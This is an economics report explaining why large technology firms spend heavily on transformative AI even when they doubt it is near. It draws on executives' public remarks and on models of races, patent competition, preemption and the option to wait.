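# Why firms bet heavily on transformative AI they think unlikely, and how much safety such a race can fund

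## The puzzle: very large bets on an outcome thought unlikely

Transformative AI is AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people do, with very large economic effects. Several of the largest technology companies are spending record sums on chips and data centres, partly in the hope of building it first. Yet some people who run, oversee or finance such companies doubt that it is close. One possible explanation for spending anyway, from the economics of races, is that a small chance of winning can be worth a lot to a firm if a rival would otherwise win.

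Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave a short version of this reasoning on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said an AI bubble was "quite possible", according to the excerpts in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. The companies that built railways and internet fibre took on too much debt, he said, demand faltered for a couple of years, and many of them went out of business. He still intended to build. Wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, he said, but "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). If superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) turns out to be possible in three years, and Meta has built as though it would take five, then Meta is "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. Molla's *Zuckerberg* reports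 him adding that, for a company like Meta, the danger is probably in not being aggressive enough.

Zuckerberg thinks it is worse for a firm to build too late for superintelligence than to build too early. This doesn't commit him to the view that superintelligence is near, because he raises the three-year timeline only as a possibility. Someone who thought that timeline quite unlikely could make the same argument if building too late were bad enough. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, has made nearly the same comparison. In a remark that appears in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*, he called the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, and pointed out that the infrastructure stays useful to Alphabet either way.

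Zuckerberg also treats a data centre built too early as less than a total loss. In October 2025 he told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more. Meta would "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence came later, Meta would use the spare computing power in its existing business. In the worst case, it would slow its building for a while until it needed more capacity.

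The sums have grown since. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta now expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. Zuckerberg recalled the decision behind it in an October 2026 interview, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). At the end of 2025, before he had seen the new models, Meta was about to spend "like $100 billion, $200 billion", and he asked his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, whether Wang was sure it would work. Wang answered that this was not clear at all, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026). Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took Wang aside many times to warn him that failure would be very bad financially.

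The doubt in that story, though, was about whether Meta could produce a good model. Li told Wang that "this model has to work". A firm can be sure that superintelligence is coming but unsure that it will be the one to build it, or the other way round. Its expected gain from the race depends on both probabilities.

### Who doubts, and what they doubt

Zuckerberg is a poor example of someone betting against his own beliefs. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), he said that the things Meta expected seemed to keep happening sooner. In August 2026, he told Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, that Meta was very close to having substantially stronger models.

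The lowest estimate comes from Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM. In late 2025 he put the chance that current AI technologies lead to AGI at between 0 and 1%, as IT Jungle (2025) reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual term for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Krishna also named the race to reach AGI first as part of the motive for the build-out, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there’s ‘no way’ hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will ...*. But his estimate covers only the current technologies. He thinks AGI will need more than today's large language models, and someone could agree and still think AGI fairly likely by another method, perhaps one that runs on the same data centres. IBM's own spending is not much of a puzzle either, since IBM is not among the giant builders. It keeps investing heavily in generative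 AI, and Krishna denies that AI is a bubble, as Williams notes in *IBM’s Krishna*. He expects the technology to be very useful to businesses without being AGI.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft is a closer fit. In a February 2025 interview he dismissed companies' AGI announcements as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be economic growth of 5 to 10% a year. The Decoder, in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, reports that he also expected the world to build too much computing capacity, while Microsoft kept expanding its own, within limits. Nadella gave no probability, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, interprets him as meaning that AGI will not come any time soon, which seems fair given his tone. Some doubt is vaguer. A 2026 column in Platformer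 describes chief executives who mostly cannot imagine that even a true superintelligence would cost many people their jobs. They may accept the word "superintelligence" and still not believe in AI that is transformative in the sense used here.

The leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, talk quite differently. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both spoken of such AI as a matter of years, and a heavy bet by someone who thinks it that likely needs little explanation. The puzzle therefore concerns some of the large firms, their boards, and the investors who put up the money. Those investors matter because, as Zuckerberg observed in the September interview, OpenAI and Anthropic depend on continuing to raise funds, and a fund that buys a stake in a lab need not share the founders' odds. Meta's survival does not depend on AI's success,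 by his account in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025).

The dates of these statements matter because AI has kept improving. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and AI systems have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. AI still falls short of doing most of the cognitive work people do, but by much less than in 2024. Someone who gave transformative AI low odds in 2024, or even when Krishna spoke, may well give it higher odds today.

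### Odds, expected value and present value

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly someone believes something will happen. There are no past arrivals of transformative AI to count, so two well-informed people can hold very different numbers without either miscalculating. The firm's odds, written p, are the probability the firm assigns to transformative AI arriving within the life of its investment. The time limit matters. Krishna estimates that a firm has about five years to use the chips in a data centre before it must replace them, so chips bought in year one will already be gone if transformative AI arrives in year eight.

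The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For Zuckerberg's two errors, suppose that building fast wastes $200 billion (his figure) if transformative AI fails to come in time, and that building slowly costs the firm $1,800 billion (an invented figure) if it does. If p is the probability that it comes in time, the expected loss is (1 − p) × 200 from building fast and p × 1,800 from building slowly. The two are equal when p is 10%. A firm that puts p at 15% should build fast, even though it thinks it will most likely regret the expense. If the firm can use half of an early data centre in its ordinary business, as Zuckerberg told investors Meta could, the waste falls to $100 billion and the break-even probability to about 5%.

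The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed $1,800 billion cost of being out of position, which Zuckerberg did not estimate. He gave a rough figure only for overbuilding. If each error cost $200 billion, the firm would need odds above 50% to justify the bet.

Net present value also accounts for timing. A dollar in five years is worth less than a dollar now, because the firm could invest today's dollar and earn a return, so the firm discounts future sums by some rate for each year of delay. Take a project that costs $100 billion today and has a 10% chance of paying $1,500 billion in five years. Its expected payoff is $150 billion, which is $50 billion more than it costs. But at a discount rate of 10% a year, that payoff is worth only about $93 billion today, so the net present value is about minus $7 billion. The textbook rule is to invest when net present value is positive, so a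 firm following it would turn this project down.

The rule assumes that a firm that turns the project down keeps its existing business. That may be false when a rival is working on the same technology.

### When the best choice depends on a rival

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own, though the result can be bad for every firm.

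Two simple games describe how firms might end up racing. In each, firms A and B decide separately whether to build at full speed or hold back. The numbers are A's payoffs, where higher is better, and B faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

| What the firms do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A builds, B holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |
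| A holds back, B builds | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever B does, A does better by building. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back. A promise from B to hold back does not help, since A would still do better by building.

The coordination game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one payoff. Building alone now brings 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, perhaps because racing recklessly is dangerous even for the winner. Each firm now prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. There are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both build, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.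 Two firms that both want restraint can still race out of mistrust, but unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a believable assurance is enough to stop them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which game the AI companies are in. Amodei said in December 2025 that the timing of the economic value was uncertain, that a company could do too little or overextend itself, and that competition between companies and with authoritarian states created "a lot of pressure to push things". Executives in either game could say that. Seeing what a company did if it knew for certain that its rivals had slowed down would distinguish the two games.

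### Rational for whom?

People debating the AI build-out often treat three questions as one: whether the spending is rational for a single firm, whether it is good for the firms as a group, and whether it is good for everyone else.

Zuckerberg's argument is about what Meta should do, taking the rest of the industry as given. Krishna's best-known objection is about the firms jointly. He estimates that the companies chasing AGI could together build about 100 gigawatts of data centres at $80 billion per gigawatt, or $8 trillion in all, and that they would need roughly $800 billion of profit just to pay the interest. He sees "no way" to earn a return on that. Both men could be right, because in the prisoner's dilemma each firm is correct to build even though the firms as a group would be better off if none did. Altman came close to saying this about his own industry in September 2026, when he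 said, in another of the remarks that Kiplinger collected, that he was not worried about OpenAI's plans for computing capacity but was worried about the world's.

Spending that hurts the builders can help or harm everyone else. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, recalled in November 2025 that investors in the biotechnology bubble of the 1990s lost money as a group, but the world still got a couple of life-saving drugs. Zuckerberg thinks the railways and the fibre networks mostly proved more valuable than even their promoters had expected, regardless of what happened to the companies that built them. Nadella looked forward to leasing cheap computing capacity in 2027 and 2028, after others had built too much of it, and expected the largest gains from AI to go to the ordinary industries that use it. If they are right, an agreement among the builders to slow down might protect the builders' profits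 at their customers' expense, much as a cartel does.

But a race that benefits the firms in it can still harm outsiders. Dina reports an International Monetary Fund warning that the revenue commitments behind many AI deals are likely to fail at the same time as the investments that depend on them, which could spread the damage well beyond the firms. A firm that hurries may also take less care over safety, and if an unsafe system does serious harm, much of it would fall on people who had no share in the prize.

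## How a rival lowers the odds at which investing pays

A firm that no rival threatens can spend a sum c on building transformative AI. With probability p, the technology arrives within the life of the investment and brings the firm a prize W, its gain over its present position in today's money. If the firm holds back, nothing changes. Building therefore pays when pW is greater than c. The break-even odds, the lowest p at which investing beats holding back, are c/W. If c is $200 billion and W is $2,000 billion (both invented, like the other sums in this section's examples), the break-even odds are 10%. This firm must build now or never, at one fixed size, but real firms can also wait or build less.

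Economists who study research races often use a version of this rule in which the firm pays for research year by year. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, consider a firm that does not know whether an innovation is feasible. If it is, success comes at a hazard rate λ, which is the chance of success per unit of time, given no success so far. If the winner earns m a year forever, the interest rate is r and research costs k a year, then the prize is worth m/r today, and research pays as long as the firm's belief that the innovation is feasible exceeds rk/(λm). Suppose research costs $40 billion a year, success comes at 20% a year if the innovation is feasible, and the winner earns $200 billion a year, worth $2,000 billion at 10% interest. If p is the firm's belief that the innovation is feasible, a year's research returns p × 20% × $2,000 billion on average, which equals the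 $40 billion cost when p is 10%. Years without success make the firm more doubtful, and it should stop once its belief has fallen to this break-even level.

### Adding one equal rival

A second firm, identical to the first, now faces the same choice. If only one of them builds and transformative AI proves possible in time, that firm gets it. If both build, each has an even chance of arriving first. If neither builds, nobody gets it. A second builder does not make the technology more feasible, so p stays the same. The firm that comes second loses L from its existing business.

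When the rival builds, a firm that holds back loses pL on average. If the firm also builds, it is equally likely to win W or lose L, so its expected payoff is p(W − L)/2 − c. Building is therefore the better choice when p(W + L)/2 > c, or p > 2c/(W + L). The firm's stake is W + L, the difference between winning and losing.

Let L be $1,000 billion and keep the other numbers. The stake is $3,000 billion, and the break-even odds against a rival that builds are 400/3,000, or 13.3%. At odds of 15%, one firm's expected payoffs, in billions of dollars, are these:

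| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Firm builds | −125 | +100 |
| Firm holds back | −150 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms build and each expects to lose $125 billion. Either firm would expect to lose more if it cancelled its project while the other kept building.

Neither firm builds when the odds are below 10%, because building does not pay even for a firm without a rival. Both build when the odds are above 13.3%, and only one builds when they are in between. At 12%, a lone builder expects to gain $40 billion. The other firm expects to lose $120 billion by staying out, but it would expect to lose $140 billion if it also built. Each firm would rather be the one that builds, so both have a reason to announce large plans early.

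When both firms build, each expects 500p − 200, which is negative when p is below 40%. So when p is between 13.3% and 40%, both firms build, though both would be better off if neither did. A single owner of both firms would pay for only one project and would subtract one firm's loss from the other's gain, so building would pay only when p × (2,000 − 1,000) is greater than 200, or when p is above 20%.

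Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, find a similar gap in a model where two firms choose which research projects to fund. When the firms' products compete fairly intensely, a firm gains more from getting ahead of its rival than the two would gain together from sharing the innovation. Unless money is tight, separate firms then fund more projects than a joint venture would. When competition is soft, a joint venture is more likely to innovate. So a race produces excess research, from the firms' point of view, mainly where the winner takes business from the loser.

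### When the loss is larger than the prize

In the example so far, the rival has raised the break-even odds from 10% to 13.3%. A rival that builds halves the firm's chance of winning, which by itself would double the break-even odds to 20%. But it also means the firm could lose existing business by holding back, which brings the break-even odds down to 13.3%. The rival lowers the break-even odds overall only if L is larger than W, that is, if the firm could lose more from its existing business than it could gain by winning.

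Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, similarly describe patent races as the outcome of two forces, which they call the profit incentive and the competitive threat. In this report's terms, the profit incentive is W and the competitive threat is W + L.

Suppose L is $3,000 billion. The stake rises to $5,000 billion, and for a firm whose rival builds, the break-even odds fall to 8%. They stay at 10% for a firm with no rival. Between 8% and 10% there are two equilibria, one in which both firms build and one in which neither does. At 9%, a firm that builds alone expects to lose $20 billion, so it should hold back if its rival does. If its rival builds, it expects to lose $270 billion by holding back and $245 billion by building, so it should build too. With these numbers, a firm should build only if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above about 44%.

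In this coordination game, assurances could keep both firms from investing, but when the odds of success are above 10%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Because the loser now loses more than the winner gains, the two firms together would be better off without the technology, even if it were certain to work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the race to AGI has a region of this kind, which it calls the "suicide region". There, competitive pressure makes firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though the projected net present value is negative. The paper's model also includes a risk of catastrophe that grows with the speed of deployment, but the two-firm example shows that expected returns can be negative without any catastrophe, as long as a firm has a rival and something to lose.

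### Where the loss comes from

How much a firm loses by coming second depends on what it already owns. Economists have argued about this since 1962, when Kenneth Arrow compared the rewards of invention for a monopolist and for a firm in a competitive industry. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the debate. Arrow considered a new process that lowers the cost of making a product, and assumed that the inventor can permanently keep everyone else from using it. A monopolist that invents the process gains the new profits but gives up its old ones, while a competitive firm has almost no old profits to give up. The monopolist therefore has less reason to invent. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist would only be replacing itself.

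Suppose transformative AI would be worth $3,000 billion to whoever gets it first and would wipe out an older business worth $1,000 billion. The incumbent, which owns the older business, would gain a net $2,000 billion by winning, while a startup would gain $3,000 billion. Without a rival, the startup would build at odds above 6.7%, and the incumbent only at odds above 10%.

Arrow's monopolist keeps its old profits if it doesn't build, because nobody else can make the invention. If the startup can make it, the incumbent may lose its $1,000 billion whether it builds or not, so those profits are no longer a reason to hold back. The incumbent stands to gain $2,000 billion by winning and to lose $1,000 billion if the startup wins. The startup stands to gain $3,000 billion and has no existing profits to lose, so the two have equally strong reasons to race. The comparison below adds a richer incumbent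 that has $3,000 billion at risk and could make AI worth $5,000 billion, perhaps because it can sell AI through products people already use. Amounts are in billions of dollars, the cost is $200 billion in every case, and the last column assumes a rival that builds and is equally likely to win.

| Firm | W | L | Break-even odds alone | Break-even odds against a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with no older business | 3,000 | 0 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
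| Incumbent with 1,000 at risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 13.3% |
| Incumbent with 3,000 at risk | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 8% |

A rival lowers the break-even odds only for the richest firm. For a startup, a rival just makes investing less attractive, because the rival can take the prize and the startup has nothing else to protect.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that an incumbent can have more at stake than a newcomer, even when both would use the same invention. In their model, the firm that spends the most on research wins the patent for certain, as in an auction. Suppose the old technology remains good enough to compete with the new one. If the incumbent wins the patent, it keeps the whole market, worth $3,000 billion. If the newcomer wins, the two compete on price, which leaves the newcomer with $1,800 billion and the incumbent with $400 billion. The newcomer will therefore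 bid up to $1,800 billion. The incumbent will bid up to $2,600 billion, the difference between keeping the market and sharing it, so it wins. The incumbent bids more because competition would destroy some of the industry's profit, and only the incumbent can prevent that. If the new technology is so good that the old one can't compete with it, which economists call a drastic innovation, the two firms will bid the same amount.

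The result needs strong assumptions, which Gilbert lists. The highest bidder must be almost certain to win, the patent must give perfect protection, there must be no other way into the market, and the incumbent must have no competitors in the old technology. Certainty matters a great deal, because *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in races without chance, even an arbitrarily small advantage lets the leader shut out its rival. AI fits these assumptions badly. No single patent is likely to cover transformative AI, several methods might lead to it, and the large technology companies compete with one another as well as with startups. To keep newcomers out, an incumbent would have to get ahead on every promising method, because a newcomer needs only one.

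Jennifer Reinganum dropped the assumption of certainty in 1983. In her model, more research raises the hazard rate of success but never guarantees it. The incumbent keeps earning from its old product until some firm succeeds, so its own research brings forward the end of those earnings, while a newcomer has none to lose. Arrow's replacement effect therefore returns even though the incumbent has a rival, and the incumbent spends less than the newcomer on drastic innovations and on some that fall just short of drastic.

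The closer a breakthrough seems, the less an incumbent gives up by hurrying it along. An old business that earns $100 billion a year is worth $1,000 billion at 10% interest if it lasts forever. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone's breakthrough ends it, it is worth $500 billion, and if the chance is 40%, only $200 billion. Gilbert adds that when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to find plausible cases in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the newcomer. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) summarizes later work as showing that competition can encourage or discourage innovation, depending on the technology and how intense the rivalry is.

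### Which AI investors fit

OpenAI and Anthropic are the newcomers in these models. They have no older business for AI to displace, so by Arrow's argument they should be keener to invest than an incumbent that feels safe. The same is true of a fund that buys a stake in one of them, which limits how much the race can explain. A fund that thinks transformative AI unlikely cannot justify its investment by what it would lose if another lab won, because it would lose only the investment itself. It has to believe the prize is very large, or expect good returns from AI that is less than transformative.

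Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta look more like Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent, if a rival's AI would take business away from search, office software or advertising. When Pichai and Zuckerberg say that building too little is the greater risk, they imply that their companies' stakes are large, but neither has put a number on L. Zuckerberg's remark that Meta would survive if AI disappointed does not show how large L is, because it concerns the case in which nobody wins.

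The incumbent in Reinganum's model expects its existing profits to last for years. Nadella was in a fairly similar position in early 2025, when he was doubtful about AGI and was expanding Microsoft's capacity within limits. But thinking AGI unlikely would have made him cautious even without the replacement effect, so his behaviour is weak evidence for it.

Many shareholders own parts of several of these companies. A pension fund with equal holdings in both firms of the two-firm example has the same incentives as the single owner, who would build one project at odds above 20% and none below. At odds of 15%, the fund could reasonably want both companies to hold back, while each company's management, thinking only of its own firm, reasonably builds.

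The best-known evidence on which effect is stronger comes from computer disk drives. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, only IBM's disk-drive division remained in 1995, according to figures from Clayton Christensen's history that Awaya and Krishna quote. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, modeled the manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to separate the fear of displacing one's own products (the replacement effect), the wish to enter before rivals, and differences in cost. Awaya and Krishna report that in a later version of the work he attributed about 60% of the turnover among firms to the replacement effect. So profits from existing products can keep incumbents from investing even when newcomers are clearly coming. But disk drives were a component that improved over successive generations, and a manufacturer that missed one generation did not face a rival with AI that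 could do most of its work.

L also depends on whether the loser can license or copy the winner's discovery. If it can, it may benefit from the discovery, as Katz and Shapiro (1987) point out in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*. A cloud company that rents computing power to other developers, for example, might earn more if one of its customers won. If losing the race gained such a firm $500 billion, its L would be −500 and its break-even odds against a rival would rise to 26.7%. Katz and Shapiro find that industry leaders will develop major innovations only if imitation is difficult. A firm that expects to copy the winner within months has much less reason to race than one that expects to be shut out.

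AI may not displace the old business. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, show that Arrow's result can fail when a new product suits different tastes from the old one, because a monopolist may gain more by adding it than a competitor would by selling it alone. If the new product is simply better than the old one, the monopolist never has the stronger incentive to introduce it. An assistant that answers questions better than a search engine is closer to a product that is simply better. AI that designs drugs would hardly reduce search revenue, so a search company that lost the race to build it would miss a large prize but keep its business.

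### Is this Pascal's wager?

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as if God exists, because any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs any finite loss. To a sceptic, the case for building transformative AI at low odds can look like the same argument, with a prize so large that the odds stop mattering. That reasoning would justify spending any sum on anything that promised a large enough reward.

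The two-firm argument does not work that way, because W and L are finite. With a stake of $3 trillion, a firm should not build at 5%, let alone at 1%, even if its rival does. To justify a cost of c against an equal rival, the stake must be at least 2c/p. For a $200 billion project, that is $4 trillion at odds of 10%. At 1%, the top of the range that Krishna gave for current technologies, it is $40 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States. At 0.1%, it is $400 trillion, several times the yearly output of the world. Someone who really thinks the odds are that low should stay out of the race, unless the data centres would pay for themselves in some other way.

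The objection has some force, because nobody can measure W or L directly, and a board that wants to build can always assume a larger prize. A company can't lose more than it is worth, which puts a rough ceiling on L. W is harder to limit, but imitation, taxes and regulation would all reduce what a winner could keep. A firm whose estimate of the prize grows each time its estimate of the odds falls is reasoning much as Pascal did. It can guard against this by estimating W and L before anyone mentions the odds.

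A standard reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and worshipping one might offend another. Investing in AI has a similar problem, because the p in the formula is the probability that transformative AI arrives by a route the firm's investment can follow. If Krishna is right that AGI needs more than today's language models, a firm could correctly predict AGI and still have bought chips and trained researchers for the wrong method. Its chance of winning would then be much lower than the chance that somebody wins, though it could still lose L.

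Pascal's reasoning fits the AI race most closely when losing means ruin. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a nation that deploys AGI first may have only a low chance of controlling it safely, but a nation that comes second has none, so each will rationally choose to go first. If ruin is infinitely bad, any difference between the two chances justifies racing at any cost. But if the second nation keeps some chance of survival, or if its restraint makes the other nation less likely to rush, the size of the probabilities matters again, and a nation could do better by holding back.

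## Why firms do not wait for better evidence

A firm that doubts transformative AI can also hold off for a year, see how the technology develops, and then decide, a choice the two-firm example left out. Economists call this the option to wait. It has value, much like a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right to buy the share later at a fixed price. The holder profits if the share price rises enough, and loses only the price of the option if it falls.

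### What waiting is worth to a firm without rivals

The option to wait has value when a firm can't recover its investment and can learn something useful before making it. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and then stay there. At 10% interest, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has a net present value of $300. If the firm waits, it can choose to build only if the price rises. That gives it a 50% chance of gaining $850 next year, which is worth $386 today, so waiting is better. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit later developed this reasoning in the field's standard book, *Investment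 Under Uncertainty* (1994).

The AI example works the same way. With a 15% chance of success, a firm without a rival expects to gain $100 billion by building now. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology works, the firm would have a 15% chance of spending $200 billion to earn $2,000 billion, and an 85% chance of spending nothing. Discounted at 10% for the year, waiting is worth about $245 billion, so the firm should wait.

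The gain from waiting comes entirely from learning. If the firm learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only $91 billion, less than building now. The gain also depends on how much of its cost the firm loses if the technology fails. If the firm could recover about $171 billion of its $200 billion in that case, building now would be as good as waiting.

News usually arrives bit by bit, so a firm also has to decide how much good news is enough. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked this out for a project whose value, V, rises and falls at random. In Pindyck's version, the firm should pay the cost c only once V has reached a threshold V*:

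V* = c × β/(β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

Here σ is the volatility of V (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), r is the interest rate on a safe investment, and δ is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of V, such as the income the finished project would have earned. Because β is always greater than 1, the threshold is always higher than the cost. If r and δ are both 4%, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.4 times its cost when volatility is 10%, 2 times when it is 20%, and 2.8 times when it is 30%. McDonald and Siegel found that waiting until a project is worth twice its cost could be best under ordinary assumptions. A higher cost of waiting lowers the threshold. With 20% volatility, raising δ from 4% to 8% lowers it from 2 times the cost to 1.4 times.

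A simple way to add competition is to treat a rival's arrival as a random event. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a rival takes the opportunity before the firm invests. With r and δ at 4% and volatility at 20%, the threshold falls from 2 times the cost to 1.33 times. As the rival's arrival becomes more likely, the threshold approaches the cost itself, which is the ordinary net present value rule. But as *Strategic investment under uncertainty* points out, this method does not explain why rivals enter when they do.

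### The only AI company in the world

In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, uses a thought experiment to separate belief in AI from the hurry to build it. He imagines someone who is certain that AI will be as transformational as the internet and who controls the only AI company in the world. Cahn thinks this person would take their time, waiting for some revenue, seeing how liquid cooling performs, putting power plants in the right places, and changing the design of later data centres as chips and models changed. He concludes that the argument over AI spending is really about speed, and that competition between Microsoft, Amazon and Google explains much of it.

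The owner in this story already knows that AI will work, so by waiting they can only learn what to build, which may not be worth much. If a $2,000 billion prize were certain and available at once for $200 billion, a year's delay would cost about $164 billion. Cahn's answer therefore holds only if hurried building wastes a lot of money or the revenue would come slowly anyway. Both are plausible, since chips go out of date quickly and customers take time to adopt a new technology.

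Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar conclusion about companies that use AI, in a model without competitors. A company that installs a system today captures only part of the improvement in later AI, while one that waits can install the better version, so faster progress can be a reason to delay. If the company learns nothing from installing early, faster progress favours waiting whenever the chance that it will want to install later is greater than the share of improvements an early system would capture.

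Tewari's model also allows a pilot, a small project that lets the company learn something before it commits. In the AI example, suppose the company can't find out whether the technology works just by waiting, but can find out by spending $20 billion on experiments over a year. Experimenting first would be worth about $225 billion, compared with $100 billion for building everything now, so a lone firm would run the experiments.

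This does not work if firms can answer the question only by building a full-sized system. Cahn notes that the current spending will test scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. If nobody can find out what a $200 billion cluster will do without building one, a firm that waits for evidence depends on someone else to pay for the cluster.

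### What happens to the option when a rival appears

Now suppose the rival from the two-firm example builds during the year the firm waits. At odds of 15%, the value of waiting then falls from $245 billion to −$150 billion, which is worse than the −$125 billion the firm would get by building alongside the rival.

A firm that is unsure whether its rival will build has much more reason to hurry if building first would stop the rival. If building first would keep the rival out for good, the firm should build now when it sees more than about a 37% chance that the rival will otherwise build within the year. If the rival's decision does not depend on the firm's, an early start gives the firm only an even chance of winning, and it should wait unless the rival is more than about 85% likely to build. Both figures assume that a rival that has not built within the year never will.

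Real firms choose when to start, and each knows that the other is choosing too. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied two firms that can adopt a technology that becomes cheaper over time. Suppose a lone firm would do best to build in year five. Each year earlier adds $30 billion to the cost, and being first is worth $100 billion more than being second. If one firm plans to build in year five, the other gains by building in year four. The first would then prefer year three, and the other year two. Neither would build in year one, because the extra $120 billion would be more than the lead is worth. So one firm builds in year two and spends $90 billion of its $100 billion advantage on being early. If the firms could pick any day, the leader would spend the whole advantage and end up no better off than the follower.

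Economists call this rent equalization. Fudenberg and Tirole show that it need not hold with more than two firms. They also find that two firms can both adopt late, at the same time, if being first is worth little enough.

*Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) combines this race with uncertain demand. In its example, entering a new market costs 100, the interest rate is 5%, and demand grows by 1.5% a year on average with 10% volatility. A firm that will never face a rival should wait until the expected gain from entering reaches 76. With two firms, one enters as soon as the expected gain reaches about 16, because competition removes most of the value of waiting. Steven Grenadier found the same pressure among property developers, who build too soon because each wants to be first. With more competitors, firms may invest when they expect to do little better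 than break even.

Firms can also enter a race together by mistake. Suppose demand in the same example is high enough that each firm would like to be first. If they cannot coordinate, each invests at once with a probability of 45%, and there is a 28% chance that both invest together. Each then gains 14, but could have gained 28 by letting the other go first. If demand were a little lower, investing together would lose both firms money. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting*, a 1999 paper by Huisman and Kort, similarly finds that investing can be a firm's best choice even when its net present value is negative. The "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes from a timing model of this kind, with a shared disaster added.

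A race can even stop firms from using free information. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Guo Bai, 2022) presents a model in which two firms can study whether a project is good before they commit, but neither can see what the other is doing. When both are fairly optimistic, they may decide immediately without studying the project, even if studying costs nothing. This is because studying takes time, which gives the other firm a chance to move first.

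### When both rivals hold back

Fear of a race can also make firms wait longer than they would alone. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000) models two firms that can each pay once to start a research project. Each project then succeeds at a constant hazard rate, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, whose value rises and falls at random. A firm that starts first can still lose, because its rival may start later and succeed sooner. Starting also makes waiting less valuable to the rival, so the rival will hurry. Each firm may therefore prefer the race to start late. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone tries to break away near the end.

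Mutual delay becomes more likely when the prize is more volatile, when research takes longer to succeed, or when the interest rate is higher. Under Weeds's formulas, if the interest rate is 4%, the prize has no upward trend and each project has a hazard rate of 20% a year, the firms race when the prize's volatility is 20%. When volatility is 50%, they can both wait until the prize is about 1.8 times as large as the one for which a lone firm would invest. But if the hazard rate is 100% a year, so that a project takes a year to succeed on average, they race even at 50% volatility.

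As in the coordination game, a firm that expects its rival to start early should start early itself, so racing remains an equilibrium even when both firms would do better if they both waited.

The firms in Weeds's model have no existing business to lose. Huisman and colleagues study firms that already compete, can upgrade their products, and lose profits if only the rival upgrades. These firms can also hold back together, but if the profit from being the only one to upgrade is large enough, they race no matter how uncertain the future is. So if the winner of the AI race would gain an enormous prize, uncertainty may not slow the race.

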